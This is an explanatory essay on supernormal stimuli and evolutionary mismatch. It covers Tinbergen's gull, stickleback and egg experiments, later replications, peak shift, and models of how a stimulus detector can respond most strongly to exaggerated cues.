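# Supernormal stimuli and innate drives that misfire in new environments

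## Innate drives and what they stand in for

A herring gull chick gets its first meals by pecking at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. In the 1940s, the zoologist Niko Tinbergen offered chicks a series of models, and they pecked more at a thin red rod painted with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod looked little like a gull and provided no food.

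Much of what animals and people seek or avoid depends on drives, which are inborn mechanisms that make some states attractive or aversive without prior learning. Examples include hunger, pain, the liking for sweetness and sexual desire. A drive responds to a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for the thing that matters. For the chick, a red patch stands in for a parent with food. The sign and the benefit mostly went together in the surroundings where the drive evolved, but elsewhere one can occur without the other. Writers on evolution often cite processed food, pornography and contraception as human examples, though the strength of the evidence varies a good deal. The same mismatch could arise in machines, since some designs for artificial agents include an "intrinsic cost", a fixed function in which engineers specify in advance what is bad for the agent.

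### Why drives respond to signs

Fitness is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations. Although natural selection acts on fitness, an animal that simply wanted fitness could not learn how to get it. Trial and error requires a signal that an action has failed, but an action's effect on fitness appears only generations later, after the animal has died.

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, two founders of evolutionary psychology, work the point through for help between relatives. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived in 1964, a tendency to help kin can spread when

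C < rB,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative (both in units of reproduction), and r is the chance that the relative carries the same gene by descent. For full siblings r is one half. Selection therefore favours a sister who helps her brother only when C < ½B. The brother's genes do best if she helps whenever ½C < B, and their mother's if she helps whenever C < B. Suppose an act costs the sister 2 and brings her brother 3. By her own threshold she should refuse, since 2 is more than 1.5, yet her brother and her mother both gain if she agrees. Nothing in front of her shows which threshold is hers, nothing that follows shows whether she helped too much, and the people best placed to teach her gain by teaching her wrong.

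Through natural selection, traits that helped animals leave more descendants became common over thousands of generations, whether or not any animal could have noticed that they helped. An animal can therefore be wary of snakes without ever having seen a snakebite kill.

An animal also has to decide quickly. Possible courses of action multiply with every step it looks ahead, and Cosmides and Tooby argue that a system with no inborn rules of relevance could not work through them in time. Nervous tissue also takes a lot of energy to build and run; the human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A detector for red patches needs little energy, and as long as the red patches at the nest belong to parents, a detector for whole gulls would probably help a chick only slightly more.

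Cosmides and Tooby also conclude from this that the human mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms, one for each kind of problem, which many psychologists dispute. The case for proxies requires only that something inborn marks certain outcomes as good or bad before learning can start, and that the animal can detect those outcomes.

The relation between drive and fitness also has a compact mathematical form, which Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt from earlier work on programs that learn from rewards. Let E be an environment, R a candidate inner reward (what the animal finds pleasant or painful), h the course that behaviour takes as the animal learns to maximise R in E, and F fitness. The best inner reward is then

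R\* = argmax over R of the expected value of F(h, E).

The animal pursues the reward R, and fitness F enters only through selection. The formula also depends on the environment E, so a reward that was best in one environment may not be best in another. Abrantes and colleagues add that each animal's environment includes other animals, which are also changing, so evolution has no fixed reward to settle on. Some gap between drives and fitness is normal, even without modern technology.

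Many drives stop once they are satisfied, as thirst does after a drink. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that because bodily variables such as temperature have lethal limits, a drive works more as a minimum to satisfy than as a quantity to maximise. If so, how far a drive can misfire depends partly on whether it has its own stopping point and on what triggers it.

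### Executing adaptations

A proximate explanation of why a chick pecks describes the mechanism at work in the chick now. A moving red patch excites a detector, which sets off the peck. An ultimate explanation describes the evolutionary function of pecking. Chicks that pecked at such patches got fed, survived and passed the tendency on. Both explanations can be true at once, but it is a mistake to infer from the ultimate explanation that the chick pecks in order to leave descendants.

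Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, think evolutionary biologists often wrongly assume that organisms maximise fitness. In their view, known as adaptation execution, an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Those programs are adaptations, inherited designs that spread because they solved some recurring problem for the organism's ancestors. Calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about the past, as Symons (1990) also stresses in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, and the trait may or may not do any good today.

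Austin Hughes defended the rival view in 1987, in a passage that Tooby and Cosmides quote at the start of their paper. He wrote that biologists should explain widespread current behaviour by what it contributes to fitness now, and that appealing to past advantage is a weak method. His view is attractive because animals do adjust to circumstances, often very well. Tooby and Cosmides answer that an inherited rule can be conditional. In one species of cleaner fish, individuals typically start life as females, and a female turns male when she becomes the largest fish in her group. All the fish inherit the same rule, and each one's sex depends on the other fish in its group, so flexible behaviour is not evidence that the fish is tracking fitness.

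Both views predict the same behaviour in surroundings like those of the past, but they differ where a sign no longer accompanies the benefit it once indicated. Tooby and Cosmides give an example from the Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated boys and girls grew up in small groups from infancy. As adults, they showed a lack of sexual interest in one another. The proposed explanation is an inborn mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens later attraction. Among foragers, children who grew up that close were usually relatives, and inbreeding is harmful. Kibbutz children had the same close contact and later avoided one another, although they were unrelated and would have been suitable partners. A biologist who expects present fitness to explain present behaviour has to look for some hidden advantage in this avoidance. The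 method is weak because, with enough ingenuity, one can always find a candidate.

In the converse case, siblings grow up apart and meet as adults. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, cites reports that they often feel strong attraction and that knowing they are related does little to prevent it. These siblings are kin but lack the shared childhood that normally signals kinship. Neither case is an experiment, and custom may explain part of what happened in the kibbutzim, but together the cases fit a mechanism that responds to shared childhood much better than they fit one that responds to kinship or fitness.

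All of this depends on the idea of an ancestral environment, the range of conditions under which selection shaped a given drive. Tooby and Cosmides define it as a statistical composite of the conditions that bore on one particular adaptation, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it affected fitness, whereas popular accounts picture a place, usually the African savannah. The composite for the eye differs from the one for language. For the gull chick's peck, it covers which red things appeared at the nest, how often, and with what result. Under this definition, a drive may still work after its habitat changes enormously, or fail because a single detail changed.

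### Where the chain can break

The kibbutz and gull cases both involve a chain from a sign to the thing it signifies to that thing's effect on fitness. For a gull chick, a red patch signifies a parent with food, and food keeps the chick alive. The drive is a state inside the animal, such as hunger, desire or pain, that events along the chain normally raise or lower. A misfire is a response that occurs even though the chain has failed, and the chain can fail in four places. This classification and its four labels do not come from the biological literature, which has its own classifications.

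| Kind of misfire | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exaggerated cue | The sign is stronger than anything in the ancestral range, and the response rises with it | A gull chick pecks more at a banded rod than at a model of its parent's head |
| Empty cue | The sign or the pleasure occurs without the benefit it used to accompany | A sweetener tastes like sugar and supplies almost no energy |
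| Changed payoff | The sign still indicates the same thing, but that thing no longer helps | Sugar supplies energy to someone who already has too much |
| Direct relief | The drive's internal state changes without any of the events that normally change it | An opioid dulls pain while the injury stays as it was |

One object can belong in two rows. The banded rod exaggerates the cue and is also empty, since no food follows the peck. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) gives the usual account of the drive for sweetness as a rule to eat sweet food at once. The rule helped when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. It can misfire in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence. A soft drink can be sweeter than any fruit, a diet drink is sweet but provides almost no calories, and an ordinary dessert after a large dinner comes when food is not scarce.

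A supernormal stimulus is one that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. The term covers only exaggerated cues, but drives can also misfire when the cues are ordinary. A couple who use contraception, for example, respond to signals no stronger than those their ancestors responded to and feel the same pleasure, but conceive no child.

A cue of normal strength can also be deadly when what it usually signals is absent. Cofnas describes marine bacteria that carry tiny internal magnets and need water low in oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the pull towards magnetic north leads them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. In the southern hemisphere, the same pull would lead them up towards the oxygen that can kill them. His classification also has four types, but it divides cases by what fails in the organism: a trait may fail to develop, develop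 without having its effect, misrepresent the surroundings, or represent them correctly and produce the wrong response. Supernormal stimuli are one heading under the third type, so they are a small part of the field in his scheme as well.

### What counts as a mismatch

Evolutionary mismatch is the general term for inherited traits meeting conditions unlike those that shaped them. The basic reason it happens is that complex traits take many generations to change, while diets, cities and medicine can change within one. Authors disagree about what else the term requires. Lloyd and colleagues, whom Cofnas quotes, include harm in the definition, usually to fitness but sometimes to welfare. Cofnas objects that this rules out a good mismatch. Mice's mechanisms for escaping cats are useless on an island without cats, yet the mice are better off there. He counts as mismatch any change that stops a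 trait from producing the effect for which selection favoured it. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, instead applies the term when selection no longer favours gene variants that were once adaptive.

To support the claim that a drive now reduces fitness, researchers need three findings. The response must have been beneficial in the ancestral environment. An identifiable change in conditions must explain why it now fails. And the response must now reduce fitness, meaning that under the same new conditions, people with a strong response leave fewer descendants than otherwise similar people with a weak one. Comparing people today with our ancestors cannot establish this last point, because the human population has grown enormously in the surroundings that are supposed to be bad for us.

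Few studies establish the third finding, and many have other aims. *Mind the gap* (2024) presents a questionnaire that measures how mismatched a person's lifestyle is, and relates the scores to health and wellbeing. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) sets a demanding standard, but for disease. The condition must be more common or worse in the new environment, depend on a specific difference between the environments, and have a known bodily mechanism. Heart disease fits the first two criteria well. It is rare in societies that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, whose members get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial countries, and people in industrial countries who are that active have similarly low rates. This is good evidence that inactivity harms hearts, but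 it shows little about reproductive fitness, since heart disease kills mostly after the years in which people have children.

One of the clearest genetic examples from Lea and colleagues has the same gap. Certain variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in African populations and among African Americans. In the United States, where that protection is of no use, the variants raise the risk of kidney disease. The example includes a past benefit, a changed environment and a serious harm to health, but the number of kidney patients does not show whether carriers now have fewer descendants.

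Fitness and welfare can also move in opposite directions. Contraception can reduce the number of a person's descendants while making that person healthier and happier, and a strict test would still count it as a mismatch. The kibbutz case, by contrast, has a plausible ancestral benefit and an obvious changed condition, but someone who passes over a few nursery-mates and marries a person from the next settlement may lose no fitness. It is a misfire and helps show how the mechanism works, but it is not a demonstrated mismatch in the strict sense.

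The ancestral benefit is often the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can go back and measure it. Lea and colleagues use present-day subsistence societies as the best available substitute, but warn that these are not ancestral populations. Tooby and Cosmides propose inferring the past from the adaptations themselves, as one can infer from eyes that there was light. They concede that this sounds circular, since identifying the adaptations also requires knowledge of the past, but reply that many adaptations taken together constrain the answer. That may hold for a whole species, but a claim about the ancestral benefit of a single drive is still circular without independent evidence. Not every modern habit needs such an explanation. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* (2019) points out that flexible inherited mechanisms produce much cultural variety when they are working normally.

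## Tinbergen's experiments on supernormal stimuli

Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. They thought that an animal's innate responses depend on a small part of what it can see, hear or smell. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) set out the experimental evidence and the terms for describing it. A sign stimulus consists of the few features of an object or situation that set off an innate response. The releasing mechanism is the part of the nervous system that detects those features and sets off the response.

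Each response has its own releasing mechanism, so an animal can respond to different features of the same partner within a short time. A female stickleback follows a male to his nest because she sees a red fish. Once inside, she lays her eggs only after he has prodded her repeatedly with his snout. Tinbergen found that she laid just as well if he removed the male once she was inside and prodded her with a trembling glass rod instead.

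An animal may also see a feature without responding to it. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of any colour, and for a long time Tinbergen thought they were colour-blind. But when he tested them while they were feeding, they strongly preferred yellow and blue.

### Sticklebacks and red undersides

In spring a male three-spined stickleback turns bright red on the throat and belly, defends a territory and builds a nest. To find out what other sticklebacks respond to, Tinbergen used two sets of models, each including dead sticklebacks and cruder imitations. One set was red underneath, and the other, neutral set had the silver and dark green of a female. He put the models into more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and with rests between trials. The owners attacked the red models much more intensely than the neutral ones. When he replaced an owner with a red model,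 it delayed the neighbour's invasion, but a neutral model made hardly any difference. Females followed the red models and ignored or avoided the neutral ones.

Male sticklebacks attacked crude dummies with a red underside and largely ignored accurate ones without it, so the model's shape had very little effect on whether they fought. A model with a red back provoked them much less than one with a red belly. A male fought a model that Tinbergen held head down, as a threatening male holds himself, but led the same model to his nest when Tinbergen held it head up, like a female ready to spawn. Males courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly and paid little attention to a dead stickleback with a flat one.

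In his paper, Tinbergen described these results in phrases such as "much more intensely" and gave no counts of attacks, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were. The results are also evidence only for sign stimuli, not for supernormal stimuli, because a real rival in breeding condition is red too and Tinbergen did not claim that any dummy provoked more fighting than a real male. An experiment by the ornithologist David Lack has the same limitation. Robins holding a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but left a complete stuffed young robin alone. The young robin had a brown breast, so Lack's result shows how much the red matters, but not that the feathers could provoke a stronger attack than a live adult.

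### Giant eggs and oversized males

Ground-nesting birds can be undiscriminating about eggs. Herring gulls, for example, will sit on rounded objects of many sizes and colours. In his book *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described an oystercatcher, a black-and-white shorebird, choosing between an egg the size of its own, one the size of a herring gull's and a dummy egg twice as long as the gull's. The bird usually chose the largest, which it could hardly straddle. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their normal three. Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus had reported in 1937 that ringed plovers, whose own eggs are light brown with darker spots, preferred white eggs with black spots.

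Textbooks mostly repeat these results without the number of birds or trials. Choice tests also have a weakness, which Tinbergen had explained in 1948. An animal that sees two dummies at once often reacts to whichever it notices first, and a giant egg is easy to notice. The animal may also be excited by one dummy and then respond to the other. Tinbergen and his colleagues once put female grayling butterflies together with normal males and males whose scent organs they had removed, and the females accepted both equally often. A normal male's display could rouse a female, who then mated with a scentless male nearby. When the researchers presented the males in turn, the scentless ones did much worse. The oystercatcher's preference is therefore good evidence of which egg the bird goes to, but weaker evidence that a giant egg makes it keener to brood.

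A later experiment on female sticklebacks measured a preference for size more exactly. Two dummy males circled on a carousel, roughly as a courting male does. The larger one was 25 per cent longer than the largest males in the females' own population. Females followed the larger dummy more, but they divided their courtship between the two in proportion to size, and the relative area that the dummies presented to the eye best predicted the split. Eager and reluctant females divided their courtship in the same way. This preference is much milder than the popular picture of an animal that abandons the real thing for a fake, but it could still favour larger males over many generations without any change in what females respond to.

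### The herring gull's red patch

In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe tested whether the red patch on a herring gull's bill mattered to its chicks. He showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its patch painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks taken from a nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen reviewed this work in 1948 and suggested trying other colours and placing the patch elsewhere on the bill.

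Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads whose yellow bills had patches of various colours in various positions. In the data he published in April 1948 in the Dutch magazine *De Levende Natuur*, the model with a black patch drew more pecks than the one with a red patch, although textbooks usually report that the chicks pecked most at red. He later attributed the lower count for red to a mistake in his procedure. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and chicks lose interest in a model they see repeatedly, so he adjusted his figures to allow for this.

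A hypothetical example shows how the schedule could have had this effect. Suppose that a chick pecks a red-patched model 10 times when it first sees it and a black-patched model 9 times, and that each model gets one fewer peck every time it is shown again. If the experimenter shows the black patch twice and the red patch six times, black averages 8.5 pecks and red averages 7.5. Red then seems to be the weaker stimulus, although the chick prefers it when both are new.

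The reasoning was sensible, but Tinbergen had not run the experiment that would have tested it, and in his later accounts he left out the correction. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, compared the original data with Tinbergen's successive publications. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, reprints the abstract of the resulting essay. According to ten Cate, the later descriptions differed more and more from the data, including on when and how Tinbergen had done the experiment and what he had found. Tinbergen came to write that he had shown all the models equally often, which he had never done. Some time after 1953, in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* ("herring gull news"), he referred to his article of April 1948 and wrote that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects.

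Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated Tinbergen's experiment in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of his original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done, it was not the chicks' favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, the red-patched model came first and the ranking of the others stayed the same. They also confirmed that the extra showings had caused a disproportionate fall in the chicks' interest in the red-patched model.

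Tinbergen was therefore right about the chicks, and his corrected figures match the new results reasonably well. But for about sixty years, readers mistook an adjusted result for an observed one. The episode also has less to do with supernormal stimuli than its fame suggests. Red is the parents' real bill colour, so chicks that prefer red to black are responding to the normal stimulus.

### The banded rod

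The supernormal result, in which chicks preferred a banded rod to a lifelike head, comes from separate experiments that Tinbergen published with A. C. Perdeck in 1950. Herring gull chicks pecked just as much when the model's head was the wrong shape or missing, and they pecked more at an unusually long, thin bill than at a normal one. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that this was because of the chick's angle of view. A gull's bill is narrow from side to side, so it looks much thinner to a chick crouching beneath its parent than it does in profile. If they were right, the rod looked quite close to what a chick normally sees, and exaggeration would explain less of the preference.

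Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this explanation on a related species whose chicks also peck faster at the banded rod than at a parent's bill, and found little support for it. The chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or white-striped, like the rod, so the rod may appeal to an inborn preference for certain foods. Her experiments could not rule out that the response is instead a by-product of how the chicks' nervous system works, with no function of its own.

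Not every gull responds to long, thin bills in this way. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman tested chicks of the laughing gull, a North American species, on an island in North Carolina in June 1959. He held each cardboard model in front of a chick for one minute, moved it slightly and counted the pecks. Each chick saw five models in random order, so that waning interest would not always lower the count for the same model. Nine chicks saw heads that differed only in the bill.

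| Bill on the model | Mean pecks per minute |
| --- | --- |
| Sharply pointed | 26.9 |
| Normal | 26.8 |
| Long and thin | 20.7 |
| Rounded tip | 10.1 |
| Short | 10.0 |

The long, thin bill drew fewer pecks than the normal one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chicks varied a great deal. One pecked 42 times at the normal bill and 8 times at the long one, while another pecked 37 and 46 times, respectively. With so few chicks, Hailman could easily have missed a modest preference in either direction.

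Laughing gull chicks also differed from herring gull chicks in responding to the head. Among ten chicks shown a different set of models, a bill alone drew 7.1 pecks a minute, a head without a bill drew 1.1, and the two together drew 19.2. The chicks were evidently responding to more than one feature.

Hailman treats the differences between species as tentative, because researchers had used different methods and chicks of different ages. His own chicks ranged from newly hatched to starting to grow flight feathers, so many must already have taken food from a laughing gull's bill. Such experience probably affects how chicks peck. Ross-Smith found that inexperienced lesser black-backed gull chicks would peck at a wide range of things, but adjusted their pecking quickly as they gained experience. She suggests that this helps a chick learn what its parents and various foods look like while it competes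 with its siblings. A chick's response to a dummy on the day it hatches is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond later.

### How much of the response is inborn

Researchers usually test whether a response is inborn by raising an animal without the relevant experience. Tinbergen reports that one male stickleback grew up alone and built a nest before it had ever seen another stickleback. It responded to the red belly, the swollen belly and the two postures just as other males did.

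That evidence comes from a single fish, and raising animals in isolation can cause problems of its own. An animal with a very strong drive will respond to poor substitutes, because the strength of the drive and the separate sign stimuli add together. Tinbergen mentions a young corncrake, a meadow bird, that mated with the hand of the woman who had reared it in captivity. An unusually strong drive would not easily explain the stickleback's behavior, though, since the fish fought one kind of model and courted another.

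Tinbergen also describes A. Seitz's experiments on a cichlid fish, which show that learning can make courtship selective without visibly affecting fighting. Males reared normally fought simple dummies but courted only live females. A male that Seitz reared alone fought the same dummies but also courted very simple models, including a silvery ball.

Experience seems to account for most of the result obtained with the hawk/goose silhouette, the best known in ethology. In the spring of 1937, Tinbergen and Lorenz strung a rope between two tall trees at Lorenz's home in Austria and pulled cardboard shapes along it above young geese, ducks and turkeys. One shape had its wings close to one end, so it looked like a hawk with a short neck and long tail when it moved in one direction, and like a goose with a long neck and short tail when it moved in the other. The hawk alarmed young turkeys more than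 the goose did. Tinbergen and Lorenz concluded that natural selection had given the turkeys an inborn response to the outline of a bird of prey.

In *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* (2008), the historian of biology Burkhardt points out that the shape made a difference only to the turkeys in these tests. Tinbergen nevertheless wrote in 1948 that many birds flee from a short-necked shape, though he was also relying on other people's experiments with other species. In 1955 three American psychologists, Jerry Hirsch, R. H. Lindley and E. C. Tolman, tried the experiment on white leghorn chickens, did not find the effect and called the hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen and Lorenz replied that one cannot refute a claim about one species by testing another, particularly a domesticated one. Their reply is fair, but the same caution applies to generalizing from turkeys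 to other birds.

Wolfgang Schleidt, a student of Lorenz's, tested turkeys again in 1961. He found that they responded to how fast a shape moved, not to the shape itself, and that their fear faded over repeated trials. Some of his birds had grown up in windowless rooms and had never seen anything fly overhead. He proposed that the turkeys' fear depended on selective habituation, in which young birds are at first alarmed by many things that pass above them but stop responding to the ones they see often. Lorenz kept geese and ducks, so his turkeys would have had far more chances to get used to long necks than to hawks. On this account, birds that saw hawks every day and geese rarely would be more afraid of the goose.

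Shape may still have a small inborn effect. Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker reported in 1980 that the heart rates of inexperienced mallard ducklings varied more when a hawk shape passed over than when a goose shape did. Elizabeth Moore and Mueller found a similar effect in domestic chicks in 1982, although the chicks did not act obviously frightened.

Unequal exposure hid the gull chicks' preference for red and probably produced most of the turkeys' apparent fear of short necks. Testing more animals on the same schedule would not have revealed either distortion.

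The silhouettes remained popular despite Schleidt's result. Burkhardt recounts that versions of them appeared on the covers of two animal behaviour textbooks in 1966 and 1967. The Smithsonian's museum shop later sold bird-of-prey stickers to keep songbirds from flying into windows, and people still use such stickers without any evidence that they work.

### What makes a stimulus supernormal

In symbols, a stimulus S is supernormal for a given response if

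r(S) > r(N),

where N is the natural object for which the response evolved and r is the average strength of that response, in pecks per minute for instance. The comparison is a fair one only if the animals are equally motivated and have had comparable exposure to S and N.

The definition applies to one response at a time, so a giant egg could be supernormal for an oystercatcher choosing an egg without being supernormal for brooding. The natural object used for comparison must also be complete. Male sticklebacks responded more strongly to red dummies than to a dead fish without red, but that fish lacked the feature by which males recognise a rival. Tinbergen advised experimenters to compare their best dummy with the live animal, because any remaining difference in the response means that the dummy still lacks something. By that standard, the banded rod's success against a model head is incomplete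 evidence, since a real parent also moves, calls and brings food. If the rod appeals to chicks because it looks like food, the natural object to compare it with may instead be a worm.

Even a well-established supernormal response need not reduce fitness, and none of these experiments compared how many young the strong and weak responders raised. A chick that pecks at a rod for a minute loses very little before it returns to a parent that feeds it. An oystercatcher that sat on a giant dummy egg all season would presumably lose its own eggs, but only if an experimenter left the dummy there. In the wild, a female stickleback that prefers males larger than any that exist ends up with one of the largest available, which is harmful only if large males make worse mates.

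## Why a detector can respond most to something it never evolved for

The oystercatcher's preference for giant eggs cannot be an adaptation, since its ancestors presumably never found an egg too large to sit on. The preference must be a by-product of how the bird detects ordinary eggs. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would produce it, and more than one can operate in the same animal.

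### Cues that add up

Male grayling butterflies chase passing females. To find out what sets off the chase, Tinbergen and his colleagues presented males with models that differed in darkness, movement and distance. Males chased dark models more than white ones, fluttering models more than gliding ones, and near models more than distant ones, but no single feature was essential. Painting a white, gliding model dark increased chases as much as making it flutter did.

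A. Seitz found the same thing in a cichlid fish. The strength of its response depended on how many sign stimuli it saw, and hardly at all on which ones. Tinbergen called this the rule of heterogeneous summation. Different cues present together add up to one total, which determines how strong the response is. The animal's motivation adds to the same total, and the response appears only above a threshold.

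The rule explains how an experimenter can wrongly dismiss a cue. M. Leiner found that female sticklebacks still mated in red light, which hides the male's red belly, and concluded that the colour had no function. Tinbergen replied that the male's zigzag dance and the female's own readiness could keep the total above the threshold without the colour. He had watched a herring gull live for several years with one leg, which does not show that the other leg has no function. To measure what the colour contributes, an experimenter has to weaken the other cues or choose less eager females, until their response depends on the colour.

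Addition explains how a poor dummy can pass for the real thing. For a dummy to beat the real thing, at least one cue must also go on adding to the total beyond its natural value. Suppose that a bird scores possible eggs by the rule

score = 0.6 × size + 0.4 × speckling,

where a real egg has the value 1 for both cues. The weights are invented.

| Object | Size | Speckling | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
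| Real egg | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Plain dummy of normal size | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Plain dummy, twice normal size | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Speckled dummy, twice normal size | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The plain giant loses 0.4 for its missing speckles but gains 0.6 for its extra size, so it outscores the real egg. With these weights, any plain dummy more than two-thirds larger than a real egg would do the same. Because the score keeps rising with size, the bird can prefer the giant without having a mental picture of an ideal giant egg.

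Researchers have to test case by case whether a real cue behaves like this. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that the darker Tinbergen's dummies were, the more grayling males chased them. The herring gull's preference for paler eggs holds over only part of the range. Given two grey dummies on the rim of the nest, gulls consistently chose the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer a white dummy to a grey one.

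A strong cue can also set off a competing response. Herring gulls throw red objects out of their nests. When Tinbergen offered a gull a red wooden egg of normal size and shape, it repeatedly began to sit down and then stopped to peck at the egg. The egg's shape added to the total for sitting, while its colour added to the total for pecking. If the gull managed to sit, it settled, because the feel of the egg then controlled its behaviour.

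### Peak shift

Learned responses can also be strongest to a stimulus the animal was never trained on. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a disc lit with light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Some of the birds also learned that pecking at a slightly longer wavelength brought no food. When Hanson tested them on a range of wavelengths, these birds pecked most at a wavelength shorter than 550, away from the unrewarded light. The closer the unrewarded wavelength had been to 550, the further the peak moved. Birds trained only at 550 showed no such peak shift.

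Kenneth Spence had already proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded value and spreads to similar values. Going unrewarded creates an inhibition that spreads in the same way, and the animal's response is the difference between the two. Let x be the position of a stimulus on some scale, with the rewarded value at 0 and the penalised value at −1. If both tendencies follow bell-shaped curves and the inhibition is half as strong, the response is

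r(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 · exp(−(x + 1)²/2).

| x | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (penalised) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The excitation curve is almost flat near its top, while the inhibition curve is steep there. A small step above 0 therefore reduces excitation very little but inhibition considerably, and the difference between them keeps rising until x is about 0.29. In this example, the peak response is only about 6 per cent stronger than the response to the rewarded stimulus, and any stimulus beyond roughly 0.6 draws a weaker response than the rewarded one. The shift also depends on the curves overlapping. With the penalised value at −3, the peak moves only to about 0.02.

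Spence's subtraction correctly predicts the direction of the shift but doesn't account for all the results. Subtracting an inhibition can only lower the response, yet Hanson's pigeons pecked faster at their new favourite wavelength than birds trained only on 550 nm pecked at 550. The effect of the distance between the training colours also varies across experiments. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports a smaller shift in poultry chicks after training on a fine distinction than after training on a coarse one, the opposite of what Hanson's pigeons would suggest.

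Peak shift can help an animal avoid mistakes. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, let bumblebees forage among artificial flowers in which one type mimicked a more rewarding one. Depending on how common the types were, how their colours varied and how much reward they offered, the bees came to prefer new colours that they were less likely to confuse with the mimic. A flower slightly more extreme than the average good one may be rare, but it is more likely to be rewarding. The preference misfires only where the extreme colour occurs without the reward.

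### Preferences with no upper limit

Spence's account cannot explain a preference that keeps growing as the stimulus becomes more extreme, because a bell-shaped curve always comes down again. Huff, Sherman and Cohn found such a preference in an experiment published in 1975. They trained one group of rats to respond to a noise of 87 decibels and not to one of 78, and another group to do the opposite. In both groups, responding rose steadily from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one and continued to rise beyond it. The first group responded most to noises louder than 87 decibels, and the second to noises quieter than 78.

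Ghirlanda and Enquist explain both patterns by starting from the sense organs. They describe a stimulus as a list of numbers, one for how active each receptor cell is. The overlap between two stimuli a and b is

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N,

and an animal should respond more to a new stimulus s the larger the difference

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻,

where s⁺ is the stimulus that it has come to respond to, by learning or by evolution, and s⁻ is the one that it has come to ignore. An overlap differs from a similarity in one important way. Nothing can be more similar to an egg than the egg itself, but a stimulus can overlap with the egg more than the egg overlaps with itself, if it excites the same receptors harder.

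The ringed plover's preference for white eggs with black spots can illustrate this. Suppose the bird has just two receptors, one responding to the egg's ground colour and one to a spot, and take some invented values for how strongly each is excited. The sand around the nest excites both equally, so s⁻ = (0.5, 0.5). The plover's own egg is a little lighter than the sand, with darker spots, so s⁺ = (0.7, 0.3). For the sand, d = 0, and for the real egg, d = 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. For a dummy with stronger contrast, (0.9, 0.1), d = 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. The dummy scores higher because it differs from the sand in the same direction as the real egg, but by more. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat this explanation as provisional because the original experimenters tried no other patterns. If it is right, plovers should like a plain, sand-coloured egg less than their own, and a dark egg with light spots least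 of all.

Changing a light's wavelength excites some receptors more and others less, while total excitation stays roughly the same. No light of the same total strength can overlap with the rewarded light more than the rewarded light overlaps with itself, so a bird rewarded for one wavelength and never penalised for a neighbouring one should respond most to the wavelength it knows. Animals trained on a tilted line respond less and less as the tilt changes, as they do with colours, but the model does not explain this well because lines at different tilts excite almost none of the same receptors.

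*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviews experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concludes that a rearranged stimulus draws at most a slightly stronger response than the familiar one, whereas a more intense stimulus can draw a considerably stronger one. The review found the same patterns in learned and inherited responses, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormality. Size probably behaves more like intensity, because a larger object covers more of the retina. That would fit the behavior of the female sticklebacks that divided their courtship between two dummy males according to the area each presented to the eye.

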